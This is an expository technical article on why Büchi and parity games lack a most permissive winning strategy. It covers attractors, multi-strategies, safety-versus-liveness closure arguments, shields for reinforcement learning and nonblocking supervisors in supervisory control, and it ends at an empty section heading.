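# Why Büchi and parity games have no most permissive winning strategy, and what is used instead

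## Games, strategies and shields

A game on a graph is a mathematical model of a system that must keep working in surroundings it does not control. One player represents the controller, the program that picks the system's actions. The other represents the environment, everything the controller cannot decide, such as where a pedestrian walks or when a motor sticks. Computer scientists use these games to check programs and to construct controllers automatically. A controller is correct if it wins however the environment moves.

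A controller that can win can usually do so in many ways, and engineers often want to keep as many of them open as possible. If the controller only has to avoid bad situations, one winning strategy permits everything that any winning strategy permits. If it has to make progress again and again, there is generally no such strategy, and researchers have proposed several substitutes. The formal vocabulary is mostly standard. Mazala (2002), in *Infinite Games*, gives a short textbook introduction, and *Games on Graphs* (2026), a 604-page volume coordinated by Nathanaël Fijalkow, covers the present state of the field.

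### Plays, strategies and winning regions

Two players move a token around a finite directed graph in which each vertex belongs to one of them. The owner of the token's current vertex chooses an outgoing edge and moves the token along it to the next vertex, called a successor of the current one. A play is the finite or infinite path the token takes, and a history is a finite play ending at the token's current vertex. For convenience, we assume that every vertex has at least one successor, so the players can always move; Mazala shows that one can remove dead ends without changing who wins from the remaining vertices.

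A strategy is a rule that gives a player a move for each history ending in one of that player's vertices. A memoryless strategy chooses the move from the current vertex alone. A finite-memory strategy also uses one of finitely many memory values, which it updates at each step. Mazala gives an example in which a player wins only by alternating between two exits of a vertex, so no memoryless strategy wins, but one bit of memory is enough.

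A strategy wins from a vertex if every infinite play that starts there and follows the strategy meets the player's objective. The winning region is the set of vertices from which the controller has a winning strategy. For the objectives below, the environment has a winning strategy from every other vertex, and neither player needs memory to win.

### Objectives

An objective is the set of infinite plays that count as a win for the controller. Five kinds matter here.

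| Objective | What the play must do | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | never leave a given set of safe vertices | never hit a wall |
| Reachability | visit a given set at least once | get to the exit |
| Büchi | visit a given set infinitely often | keep coming back to the charger |
| Co-Büchi | from some point on, stay inside a given set for ever | settle in the storage bay eventually |
| Parity | have an even number as the smallest priority seen infinitely often | if faults keep occurring, keep repairing them |

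A parity objective assigns each vertex of the graph a natural number, called its priority. In the robot example, fault vertices have priority 1, repair vertices have priority 0 and all others have priority 2. If faults recur for ever and repairs stop, the smallest recurring priority is 1, which is odd, so the controller loses. If repairs also recur for ever, the smallest is 0, and if both faults and repairs stop, it is 2. Both numbers are even, so the controller wins in either case.

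Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are parity objectives with two priorities. A Büchi objective assigns 0 to the vertices that must be visited infinitely often and 1 to the rest. A co-Büchi objective assigns 2 to the vertices where the play must eventually stay forever and 1 to the rest. Mazala shows how to turn any game whose winner depends only on which kinds of vertex are visited infinitely often into a parity game too, on a larger graph.

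Some papers use the largest recurring priority instead of the smallest. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does so in its work on a simulated factory robot, where a user can add walls (a safety objective), green tiles (Büchi) and orange tiles (co-Büchi) while the robot is running. Replacing each priority p with N − p, where N is an even number at least as large as every priority, converts between the two conventions because it reverses the order of the priorities and preserves their parity.

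The objectives come in opposite pairs. A play fails to reach a set exactly when it satisfies the safety objective of staying outside that set for ever. *Algorithms for Büchi Games* (2008) explains that a play fails a Büchi objective exactly when it satisfies the co-Büchi objective for the remaining vertices. So when the controller has to visit the charger infinitely often, the environment tries to keep it away from the charger from some point on.

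Safety and Büchi objectives also differ in whether a violation can be detected after finitely many steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety requirement as one whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps, when no continuation can repair it. For example, a robot that must never hit a wall has permanently violated that requirement once it hits one. But if the robot must keep returning to its charger, it can go a thousand steps without a visit and still meet the requirement, because it may yet go there and keep going back. Requirements of this second kind, that something good must eventually happen, are called liveness requirements.

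### Forcing a visit: attractors

Most algorithms for these games rest on one construction. The controller's attractor of a set T is the set of all vertices from which the controller can force the token into T. To compute it, start with A₀ = T and let Aᵢ₊₁ consist of

- every vertex already in Aᵢ,
- every vertex of the controller with at least one successor in Aᵢ,
- every vertex of the environment whose successors all lie in Aᵢ.

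Stop when a step adds nothing.

A robot moves between a dock d, a hall h and a crossing c. The controller owns d and h, and the environment owns c. The robot can go from d only to h, from h to d or c, and from c to h or d. Which vertices lie in the controller's attractor of {d}?

- A₀ = {d}.
- A₁ = {d, h}, because the controller can move from h to d. The crossing c does not join yet, since the environment could move from c to h.
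- A₂ = {d, h, c}, because both successors of c now lie in A₁.

The controller can therefore reach the dock from anywhere. Now add an edge from c to itself, meaning that a person may stand in the crossing for as long as they like. At every step c has a successor outside the set, itself, so it is never added and the attractor remains {d, h}. From c the environment can keep the robot away from the dock forever.

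The construction also gives the controller a strategy, which is to move from a vertex added at some step to one added earlier. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) note in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* that this memoryless strategy reaches the target in at most as many steps as the graph has vertices. The construction takes time proportional to the number of vertices and edges.

The environment also has attractors, which solve safety games. The environment's attractor of the unsafe vertices is the set of dangerous vertices, and all other vertices form the winning region. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a delivery drone flying among buildings in a southwest wind. One cell is dangerous even though a drone there has not hit anything, because the wind can carry the drone into a building whether it heads north or east.

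### Multi-strategies and how to compare them

After each history, a multi-strategy gives a non-empty set of allowed moves instead of a single move. An ordinary strategy is the special case in which every set has one move. A multi-strategy wins only if every infinite play it allows is a win, including plays in which the controller keeps choosing the least helpful allowed moves.

In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz compare multi-strategies by the behaviours they allow. The behaviours of a strategy from a vertex are all finite and infinite plays that start there and follow the strategy. If the strategy does not win from that vertex, its set of behaviours from there is empty by definition, so allowing more losing plays does not make it more permissive. Strategy A subsumes strategy B if, from every vertex, each behaviour of B is also a behaviour of A.

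This order can leave two strategies incomparable, each allowing something the other forbids. For that reason two words need keeping apart:

- A **greatest** winning strategy subsumes every other winning strategy. It is also called the most permissive or maximally permissive strategy.
- A **maximal** winning strategy is one that no other winning strategy strictly subsumes. There may be several, or none.

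Bernet and colleagues give a small example that covers only memoryless strategies. The controller owns three vertices: a and b with priority 2, and c with priority 1. The token can go from a to b or c, from c only to b, and from b to a or back to b. If the token goes round the loop a, c, b forever, the controller loses because priority 1 keeps recurring. A memoryless strategy can break the loop by blocking either the edge from a to c or the edge from b to a, and can then allow all the other edges. Both strategies are maximal among the memoryless winning strategies, since adding the missing edge would restore the loop. Neither subsumes the other, so there is no most permissive memoryless winning strategy.

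Bernet and colleagues give two reasons for wanting the larger set of behaviours. A fault may make an action unavailable for a while, and a controller with an alternative can carry on instead of waiting. An engineer may also want to refine the controller later, which is impossible if the first version has already ruled out the behaviour the refinement needs. Bouyer and colleagues add that one can combine multi-strategies made for different objectives, ideally into one that wins for all of them.

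### Markov decision processes

In many applications, chance models the environment better than an opponent does. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states with an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and each action available there. A strategy in an MDP is usually called a policy, and it may choose actions at random. A policy wins surely if every run that can occur under it meets the objective, and almost surely if the runs that meet it have total probability 1. Suppose a door opens with probability 1/2 each time a robot pushes it. A robot that keeps pushing gets through almost surely, because the probability of n failures in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which tends to zero. It does not get through surely, because the run in which the door never opens is possible, though it has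 probability 0. If an opponent controls the door instead of chance, the MDP becomes a two-player game, which the robot loses because the opponent can keep the door shut forever.

### Shields

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses numerical rewards to find a good policy by trial and error, and some of the trials may be harmful. A shield keeps the agent from taking actions that would break a formal requirement, both while it learns and afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing safety at run time and described two places to put the shield.

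A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses an action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines it as a function from states to sets of allowed actions, from which the agent picks. In game terms, this is a memoryless multi-strategy, and a pre-shield that also depends on the history is a general multi-strategy. A post-shield acts after the agent has chosen. It takes the state and the chosen action, and returns the same action if it is safe or a replacement if it is not.

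The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is largely practical. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as input. A post-shield works with any agent, even one that has finished learning, but the survey on shields warns that overwriting actions can confuse a learner about which action led to which reward. The survey recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed.

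Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres a second, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. They model this as a safety game with 602 states and compute its winning region. The shield allows every action that is certain to keep the game inside that region. It therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which is enough to fill the tank from 94 litres but not from 93.

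The shield should block as little as possible, mainly because the agent in this example is supposed to save energy and nobody knows in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The designer computes the shield from the safety requirement, without using the reward, so any safe action it blocks might belong to the best policy. According to the survey, a learning algorithm that converges without a shield also converges with a fixed one, but it can then do no better than the best policy the shield allows. Alshiekh and colleagues call the corresponding requirement minimum interference, which means that the shield forbids only actions that could endanger safety.

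*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) compares shields by the policies they leave entirely unchanged. Classical safety shields do as well as possible on this measure, because they never change a policy that is already safe. This can fail when the requirement tolerates some risk. Suppose the probability of disaster may be at most 0.5, and a coin toss sends the agent to one of two states, each with a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states is acceptable, but one that takes it in both is not. A safe shield can allow either of the two policies that take the fatal action in one state, but not both policies, because the agent could then combine them and take the fatal action in both states. This example therefore has several maximal safe shields but no greatest one.

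### The wait-or-go game

A game with two vertices and three edges illustrates the problem with recurring progress. The controller owns both vertices, so the environment makes no choices. Vertex w has priority 1 and vertex g has priority 0. One edge from w leads back to w (wait) and another leads to g (go). The only edge from g leads to w. The Büchi objective is to visit g infinitely often. For example, a robot might wait in a bay at w and deliver a parcel each time it goes to g. Since g has only one outgoing edge, a multi-strategy only has to specify, after each history that ends in w, whether to allow waiting, going or both.

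## Why safety games have a greatest winning strategy and Büchi games do not

The controller loses a safety game by making one wrong move, after which the environment can force the token into an unsafe vertex. A strategy that blocks exactly those moves wins and blocks no more than it must. In a Büchi game the controller can also lose without making any wrong move, by delaying progress forever. No single delay loses the game, so a strategy doesn't have to block any particular one, but a winning strategy must eventually block some delay.

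Bernet and colleagues proved in 2002 that every safety game has a greatest winning strategy, and that any parity game that has one differs from a safety game only in its labels.

### Safety games: allow every move that stays inside

The winning region W consists of the vertices outside the environment's attractor of the unsafe vertices. The proposed greatest strategy allows the controller to move from each of its vertices in W to any successor in W, but to no other successor.

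This strategy always leaves the controller a move, because a controller's vertex with no successor in W would belong to the attractor. It also wins from every vertex of W, because every vertex of W is safe and the play never leaves W. The controller's moves stay in W by definition, and the environment's vertices in W have all their successors in W.

The proposed strategy also subsumes every other winning strategy. Suppose a winning strategy τ allowed a play that starts in W and leaves it. From the first vertex outside W, the environment could force the token into an unsafe vertex, so τ would also allow a losing play, contradicting the assumption that τ is winning. Every play that τ allows from W therefore stays in W, and the proposed strategy allows all such plays. From a vertex outside W, neither strategy wins, so both sets of behaviours are empty by definition.

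The greatest strategy depends only on the current vertex, but it includes even strategies that use the whole history. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, restate it as a list of forbidden edges, those from a controller's vertex in W to a vertex outside W. Computing the list takes time proportional to the number of edges. In their example, the unsafe vertex is f, the controller wins from a, b, c and d, and the only forbidden edge goes from d to e. The shield for the hot-water tank works the same way.

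The argument carries over to requirements that concern several consecutive states. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) applies it to a game whose positions are windows of states instead of single vertices. If a winning strategy permits an action at a winning window, every window that can follow that action is also winning, so the computed set of allowed actions contains it.

### The wait-or-go game has no greatest winning strategy

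In the wait-or-go game, the controller can win from both vertices, so the winning region is the whole graph. The method for safety games allows every move that stays inside the winning region, so here it would allow every move. The controller could then wait at w forever and never make a delivery.

A winning strategy must therefore limit waiting. For each k = 0, 1, 2, …, let Sₖ be the strategy that always allows going and allows waiting at most k times in a row. Every Sₖ wins because it makes at least one delivery in every k + 2 moves: up to k waits, one move to g and one move back. Each strategy strictly subsumes the one before it, since Sₖ₊₁ allows everything Sₖ allows, plus one more wait in a row.

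Suppose a strategy subsumes every Sₖ. Starting from w, it must allow n waits in a row for every n, because Sₙ does. So however long the controller has waited, the strategy allows it to wait once more. A controller that waits forever therefore follows the strategy at every step and loses, so the strategy is not winning. Since no winning strategy subsumes every Sₖ, there is no greatest winning strategy.

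Even together, the strategies Sₖ do not cover every winning play. A controller that waits n times before the nth delivery delivers infinitely often but eventually exceeds every fixed limit on waiting. The strategy "wait at most n times before the nth delivery" wins and allows this play, so no Sₖ subsumes it.

The lack of a most permissive winning strategy is a problem for a shield that must meet the minimum-interference requirement of Alshiekh and colleagues. In the wait-or-go game, no single wait endangers the deliveries, because the controller can always choose to go next. A shield that forbids only dangerous actions would therefore forbid nothing and would not guarantee a single delivery. A shield that guarantees deliveries must at some point forbid a wait that another correct shield would allow. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues give this lack of permissive strategies as one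 reason why shielding for liveness is harder than shielding for safety.

### One losing path inside the winning region is enough

The same argument works in any parity game, even when the environment also makes moves. Bernet and colleagues show that the game has no greatest winning strategy if some infinite path stays in the controller's winning region but is losing for the controller. This path can include moves by both the controller and the environment.

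Fix any winning strategy σ. For each finite prefix u of P, define a strategy σᵤ as follows:

1. As long as the play agrees with u and has not reached its end, allow only the next move along u.
2. When the play reaches the end of u, or when the environment moves away from u, start σ afresh from the current vertex, as if the play had begun there.

Each σᵤ is a winning strategy. When σ takes over, the token is in W. If the play has reached the end of u, this holds because all of P lies in W. If the environment has moved away from u, it did so from one of its own vertices in W, and all successors of such a vertex lie in W, since otherwise the environment could have moved to a vertex from which it wins. So σ wins from the point where it takes over. The earlier moves do not matter, because a parity objective depends only on the priorities that occur infinitely often.

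Suppose that a strategy subsumes all the σᵤ. Each prefix u is a behaviour of σᵤ, occurring when the environment makes its moves in u, so u is also a behaviour of the larger strategy. That strategy therefore allows every step of P, and it is not winning because P is a losing play.

The example of the robot with a dock d, a hall h and a crossing c shows what the σᵤ look like. From c, the environment sends the robot to h or d. Vertex d has priority 0 and the other two have priority 1, so the robot must keep returning to its dock. It can win from everywhere by always going from the hall to the dock. The path h, c, h, c, … stays in the winning region but loses because it never reaches d.

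For the prefix h, c, h, c, h, the strategy σᵤ sends the robot to the crossing twice, provided that the environment returns it to the hall both times, and then sends it to the dock. If the environment sends the robot to the dock earlier, the strategy switches to the simple rule immediately. A similar strategy exists for every number of trips to the crossing. Any strategy that allows every move these strategies allow also lets the robot shuttle between the hall and the crossing for as long as the environment keeps returning it to the hall, possibly forever.

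### When a greatest strategy does exist

The converse also holds, which gives an exact criterion: **a parity game has a greatest winning strategy if and only if every infinite path that stays in the winning region wins.**

If all these paths are winning, then the strategy that allows every move inside W is winning, because it produces only such paths. As in a safety game, it also subsumes every other winning strategy, because a play that leaves W reaches a vertex from which the environment can win, and no winning strategy allows that.

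In this case Bernet and colleagues relabel the game, giving priority 0 to the vertices in W and priority 1 to all others. This produces a safety game with the same greatest strategy. In this sense safety games are the only parity games that have a greatest winning strategy.

Once W is known, the criterion is easy to check. An infinite path in a finite graph eventually stays among the vertices that it visits infinitely often, and it loses if the smallest priority among them is odd. A greatest winning strategy therefore exists exactly when W contains no cycle whose smallest priority is odd, where a cycle may pass through a vertex more than once. In a Büchi game, this holds exactly when deleting the vertices of priority 0 from W leaves no cycle.

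A small change to the robot game makes it pass the test. In the new version, the crossing leads only to the dock, and the hall has an added door to a stairwell from which the robot can never return. The winning region consists of the dock, the hall and the crossing. Without the dock, the only edge left runs from the hall to the crossing, so there is no cycle. The greatest winning strategy blocks the door to the stairwell and allows every other move. The robot can detour through the crossing any number of times, because every route inside the winning region returns to the dock within three moves.

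The same holds in every Büchi game that meets the criterion. If the winning region contains m vertices of priority 1 and no cycle among them, a play can visit at most m of them in a row, so it reaches a vertex of priority 0 at least once in every m + 1 moves. A Büchi game has a greatest winning strategy only when staying in the winning region is enough to guarantee infinitely many visits to priority 0.

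### Why step-by-step permission cannot express "eventually"

The impossibility proofs for the wait-or-go game and for parity games in general both end by using the fact that a strategy that allows every finite prefix of an infinite path also allows the whole path. Bernet and colleagues state this as a lemma. It holds because a multi-strategy allows or forbids moves one at a time, so any play that violates it does so at a particular move, and the finite prefix ending with that move already violates it.

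A set of infinite sequences is closed if it contains every infinite sequence whose finite prefixes are all prefixes of members of the set. The infinite behaviours of a multi-strategy from a given vertex always form a closed set, but the plays that meet a Büchi objective usually do not. In the wait-or-go game, for every n, the player wins by waiting n times and then making deliveries without waiting again. As n grows, these winning plays share longer and longer prefixes with the play in which the player waits for ever, which is losing.

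This difference is what mathematically distinguishes safety from liveness. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) identify the safety properties with the closed sets. They define a liveness property as one for which every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. These are the dense sets. One of their examples is freedom from starvation, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often, just as a Büchi objective requires infinitely many visits to accepting states. They point out that the "good thing" that must happen is then an infinite collection of events, not a single event.

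Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and that only one property is both, namely the set of all sequences. Their last observation leads to the criterion for greatest strategies by a second route:

- Consider only the infinite paths from some vertex that stay in W. The winning ones are dense among them, because after any finite path in W the controller can switch to a winning strategy and its play then wins.
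- Some winning strategy allows each of these winning paths. It follows the path and switches to a fixed winning strategy if the environment moves away from it. A greatest winning strategy would therefore have to allow all the winning paths in W, and it may not allow any others.
- The infinite behaviours of a multi-strategy form a closed set, so the winning paths in W would have to be closed as well as dense. The only such set contains every path in W.

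A parity objective therefore requires the controller to stay in the winning region and to make progress while there. A single multi-strategy can keep the controller in the region without blocking anything unnecessarily. But unless progress is automatic, every multi-strategy that enforces it forbids something harmless.

The same obstacle arises in supervisory control, where a supervisor may disable some of a machine's events but cannot force events to happen. Moor (2017), in *Supervisory Control of Non-Terminating Processes*, explains it using closed sets. Any intersection of closed sets is closed, and so is any finite union, but an infinite union may not be. A greatest solution is usually obtained as the union of all solutions, and there can be infinitely many of them.

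Moor's example is a machine that holds two workpieces and feeds them to its surroundings one at a time. It sends a signal when it becomes empty, and a reload fills it. The supervisor can block reloading but not feeding. Workers can maintain the machine only when it is empty, so the specification requires that the empty signal keeps occurring. The largest behaviour that meets this requirement includes refilling a half-empty machine any finite number of times before letting it run out. No supervisor can implement this behaviour, because one that always permitted another refill would permit refilling for ever.

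Moor suggests allowing a reload only immediately after the empty signal. This works, but it rules out every early reload, including harmless ones. If the specification forbids reloading a machine that is not empty, then the specification is a closed set, so the union of all solutions is also a solution and a greatest supervisor exists.

Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt (2020), in *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes*, describe a game that resembles a Büchi game but has a greatest strategy, which they call surprising because ordinary Büchi games do not. The supervisor in their game only has to keep certain states reachable, and the theory assumes that the machine will eventually reach them by itself. The liveness requirement therefore falls on the machine, and the supervisor's remaining task is to stay inside a set.

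### Reachability and co-Büchi games

A target that the controller has to reach only once can also rule out a greatest winning strategy. Zhu and De Giacomo, in *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications*, prove this for the task "eventually do b", where the agent can do b whenever it likes. They compare multi-strategies by the ordinary strategies they contain, not by plays. Suppose that one winning multi-strategy contained every winning ordinary strategy. Among the ordinary strategies in it, take one that first does b at the latest step, and change it so that it first does b one step later. The new strategy still wins but lies outside the multi-strategy, which is a contradiction.

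The proof needs a latest step at which b can come, and the closure property guarantees one. If the multi-strategy allowed b to come arbitrarily late, it would also allow b never to come.

Zhu and De Giacomo nevertheless state that maximally permissive strategies exist for reachability. They use the term for the set of all winning ordinary strategies, which always exists, whether or not a single multi-strategy can represent it. They describe this set with one multi-strategy that keeps the play in the winning region, another that brings it closer to the target at every step, and a rule that the controller must eventually switch to the second. This rule is a liveness condition, which no multi-strategy can express, so their result is compatible with the theorem of Bernet and colleagues.

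A co-Büchi example has two vertices, x with priority 2 and y with priority 1, both belonging to the controller. From x the controller can stay or go to y, and y leads back to x. The controller wins if it eventually stays at x forever. The strategy "leave x at most k times" wins for every k. A strategy that subsumes all of these lets the controller leave x infinitely often, in which case priority 1 recurs and the controller loses. The limit k applies to the whole play, whereas the limit on waiting in the wait-or-go game restarts after each delivery.

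### No maximal winning strategy either

A winning strategy is maximal if no other winning strategy strictly subsumes it. The wait-or-go game has no maximal winning strategy either, so an engineer cannot settle for one in place of a greatest strategy.

Let σ be any winning strategy, and suppose the controller waits at w from the start of the play. Since σ wins, it cannot allow waiting forever, so after some number of waits it allows only going. We define a new strategy that follows σ but allows one more wait at that point. If the controller takes the extra wait, the new strategy makes it go to g next and restarts σ when the token returns to w. The new strategy still allows every play that σ allows, because it differs from σ only in allowing the extra wait and what follows it. Each additional play continues as a play of σ after finitely many moves, so it wins too. The new strategy therefore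 strictly subsumes σ, so σ is not maximal.

Repeating this enlargement never produces a final strategy. The strategies allow longer and longer waits at the start of the play, and a strategy that permitted everything they permit would also allow waiting forever, and so would not be winning.

The wait-or-go game is typical in this respect. In any parity game, two winning strategies σ and τ have a winning strategy that subsumes both. After each history, let the combined strategy allow

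- the moves that σ allows, if the history follows σ but not τ,
- the moves that τ allows, if the history follows τ but not σ,
- the moves that either of them allows, if the history follows both.

Every finite prefix of a play of the combined strategy is then a behaviour of σ or τ. Infinitely many of these prefixes are behaviours of the same strategy, and therefore all of them are, because every prefix of a behaviour is itself a behaviour. By the closure property, that strategy allows the whole play, so the play is winning.

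Now suppose that σ is a maximal winning strategy and τ is any other winning strategy. Their combination subsumes σ but cannot allow more than σ, because σ is maximal. So σ already allows everything τ allows. A maximal winning strategy in a parity game is therefore always the greatest one. If the game has no greatest winning strategy, every winning strategy can be strictly enlarged.

The combination works for any finite number of strategies but not for infinitely many. In the wait-or-go game, every prefix of the play in which the player waits for ever belongs to some Sₖ, but longer prefixes need larger k, so no single Sₖ contains them all.

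The combination also relies on judging each play by itself. A limit on the probability of disaster applies to all the plays of a policy together, and maximal solutions can then exist without a greatest one. The coin-toss example of Heck and colleagues, for instance, has several maximal safe shields but no greatest one.

### Memoryless strategies and relabelled games

A finite game, however, has only finitely many memoryless strategies, so if the controller can win at all, some memoryless winning strategy is maximal among the memoryless ones. There may be several such maximal strategies. The three-vertex game of Bernet and colleagues has two, one that blocks the edge from a to c and one that blocks the edge from b to a.

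With memory, the controller need not choose between these strategies in advance. The combined strategy allows both edges until the play uses one, then blocks the other. Bernet and colleagues describe a more permissive strategy, which allows the move from b to a as long as the play has passed through c fewer than, for example, five times. After the fifth visit the token stays at b, which has priority 2, so the controller wins. A limit of six visits also wins and permits more plays, as does each larger limit, so no limit is the most permissive. Once the controller may count, the two maximal memoryless strategies are no longer maximal, and neither is any other strategy. Any fixed limit on memory leaves finitely many strategies, some of which are maximal among these, but a controller with more memory can use a more permissive one.

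Bernet and colleagues warn that a game can have a greatest memoryless winning strategy without being a safety game. The game with vertices x and y is an example. A memoryless strategy that ever allows the move from x to y allows it every time, so it allows a losing play. Staying at x is therefore the only memoryless winning strategy, and so the greatest memoryless one. It is not the greatest winning strategy overall, because "leave x at most once" strictly subsumes it. The wait-or-go game is another example, since its only memoryless winning strategy is to go every time. An engineer who searched only among memoryless strategies would find a unique best answer in both games and might not notice how much it forbids.

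Giving priority 0 to every vertex in the winning region and priority 1 to every other vertex turns any parity game into a safety game that the controller wins from the same vertices. But the greatest strategy of this safety game may lose the original game, because the relabelling changes which plays win. In the game with x and y, both vertices receive priority 0, so the greatest strategy of the safety game allows every move. The controller can then visit y infinitely often, which wins the safety game and loses the original one.

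The relabelling in the theorem of Bernet and colleagues must preserve the greatest winning strategy as well as the winning region. This is possible only if every path in the winning region is already winning for the controller. In any other parity game, the greatest strategy of the relabelled game guarantees only that the controller can still win from the current position.

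## Keeping progress possible without forcing it

Many engineers settle for a strategy that keeps progress possible without forcing it. They enforce the part of the task that has a most permissive strategy and leave the rest to the machine, its operator or a learning agent. Bernet and colleagues say that discrete controller synthesis theory concentrates on safety partly because games other than safety games lack most permissive strategies.

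### Nonblocking supervisors

Ramadge and Wonham laid the foundations of supervisory control in 1987. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) restates their theory for readers who know games better than control engineering. The machine to be controlled, called the plant, is a finite automaton whose transitions are labelled with events. Its marked states are those where it has completed a task. After each history, the supervisor chooses which controllable events to disable, but it cannot disable uncontrollable ones. The plant then performs any one of the enabled events.

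Ehlers and colleagues use the example of a coffee machine. Pressing the button starts an order, after which the machine can grind, brew and deliver the cup. Delivery returns the machine to its idle, marked state. There are two recipes: grind once and brew twice, or grind twice and brew three times. The supervisor can disable grinding, brewing and delivery, but not the button. After the first grind, it enables both grinding and brewing, which leaves the choice of recipe to the machine. After a second grind, it enables only brewing, and it enables delivery once a recipe is complete.

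If the supervisor only had to prevent wrong recipes, it could disable everything it controls, and the machine would make no coffee at all. Supervisors must therefore also be nonblocking, which means that every history that can occur under the supervisor has a continuation that ends in a marked state. Write L(S/G) for the finite event sequences that plant G can produce under supervisor S, and Lₘ(S/G) for those that end in a marked state. Then S is nonblocking if

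L(S/G) = the set of all prefixes of sequences in Lₘ(S/G).

This rules out deadlocks, in which the plant is stuck in an unmarked state, and livelocks, in which it keeps moving among unmarked states with no way to reach a marked one.

The supervisor does not guarantee that any coffee is delivered. While the machine is working on an order, it ignores further button presses, which the model represents as events that leave the state unchanged. A customer can therefore keep pressing the button forever, producing an infinite run with no delivery. The supervisor is still nonblocking, because after any number of presses the machine could grind, brew and deliver.

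### Why a greatest nonblocking supervisor exists

If a plant has any safe and nonblocking supervisor, it has a greatest one. Ehlers and colleagues prove this by uniting supervisors. Given any collection of safe nonblocking supervisors, finite or infinite, the united supervisor enables an event after a history h if some member of the collection allows h to occur and enables the event after h.

- Every history of the united supervisor is then a history of some member, by induction on its length. Since that member is safe, the history is safe.
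- The same member is nonblocking, so it allows a continuation of the history that ends in a marked state. The united supervisor allows everything the member allows, including this continuation.

Uniting all safe nonblocking supervisors therefore gives a supervisor that is itself safe and nonblocking and subsumes every other.

The union of finitely many winning strategies for a parity objective is also winning, but the union of infinitely many may not be. Unions of nonblocking supervisors have no such limit, because nonblocking is a condition on finite histories, and at least one of the supervisors already allows each finite history in the union.

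The restriction to members under which h can occur is necessary. Ehlers and colleagues describe a plant that can perform c₁ and then c₂, where every state is marked and the specification forbids c₂. One supervisor disables c₁ and enables c₂, which is safe because c₂ cannot happen before c₁. Another enables c₁ and disables c₂. If the united supervisor enabled whatever either enables, it would allow c₁ followed by c₂, which neither allows alone.

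The usual textbook proof uses languages, which are sets of event sequences. A language K is controllable if, whenever h is a prefix of a sequence in K and the plant can continue h with an uncontrollable event u, hu is also a prefix of a sequence in K. Any union of controllable languages is controllable, so every specification contains a largest controllable language, called its supremal controllable sublanguage. The completed sequences under the greatest supervisor are exactly the members of this language. If it is empty, no suitable supervisor exists. It would be empty for the coffee machine if the supervisor could not disable grinding, since the machine could then grind three times and spoil both recipes.

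The standard algorithm for computing the greatest supervisor combines the plant and the specification into one automaton. It then deletes every state from which an uncontrollable event breaks the specification or leads to a deleted state, and every state with no remaining path to a marked state. It repeats both checks until nothing changes. For a plant with n states and a specification with m, this takes time of order n²m² in the worst case.

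The algorithm must repeat the check for paths because deleting one state can cut off others. Suppose a plant can move back and forth between two unmarked states p and q, and its only route to a marked state goes from q through r, where an uncontrollable event may permanently break the machine. Initially, p, q and r all have a path to a marked state. The algorithm must delete r because of the possible breakdown, which leaves p and q without a path. A shorter algorithm in the appendix of Ehlers and colleagues checks for paths only at the start, so it would keep p and q and leave the plant in a livelock.

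### "Can complete" and "must complete"

Suppose the robot in the wait-or-go game can also take a ramp at w into a pit it can never leave. Suppose also that g, where it delivers a parcel, is marked. The two requirements then lead to different answers.

| | A delivery must always remain possible | Deliveries must keep happening |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp into the pit | blocked | blocked |
| Going to g | allowed | allowed |
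| Waiting at w | always allowed | blocked after some finite delay |
| Greatest strategy | blocks only the ramp | does not exist |

Ehlers and colleagues make the same comparison for a task that needs to be completed only once. A system can move between states 1 and 2, and from either it can go to state 3, where the task is complete. If the task must be completed, there is no greatest strategy, for the same reason as in the wait-or-go game. If completion only has to remain possible, the strategy that blocks nothing is correct, and no strategy can be more permissive.

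In the branching-time logic CTL, which describes all possible futures of a system at once, "must complete" is written AF p, meaning that p eventually holds on every path. "Can always complete" is written AG EF p, meaning that from every reachable point, some path leads to p. Ehlers and colleagues reduce the search for a greatest nonblocking supervisor to the search for a greatest strategy for a formula of the form AG EF p.

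The impossibility theorem for parity games does not apply to AG EF p, because AG EF p is not an objective in the theorem's sense. An objective is a set of winning plays, so each play wins or loses regardless of which other plays the strategy allows. In the original wait-or-go game, a strategy that allows both moves is nonblocking, and one that never allows going is blocking. The only infinite play under the second strategy is to wait for ever, which is also possible under the first. No set of winning plays can therefore make the first strategy winning and the second losing.

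"Possible" also has a weaker meaning here than in a game against an opponent. A nonblocking supervisor only needs a path to completion to exist, and that path may depend on helpful choices by the plant. In the example of the robot that moves between a dock, a hall and a crossing, a person may stand in the crossing for as long as they like. If the dock is marked, a nonblocking supervisor lets the robot enter the crossing, because the person might step aside. A controller that stays in the winning region of the Büchi game keeps the robot out, because it could not force a return to the dock from the crossing. The appropriate version depends on whether the designer trusts the surroundings to cooperate eventually.

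### Supervisors for infinite behaviour

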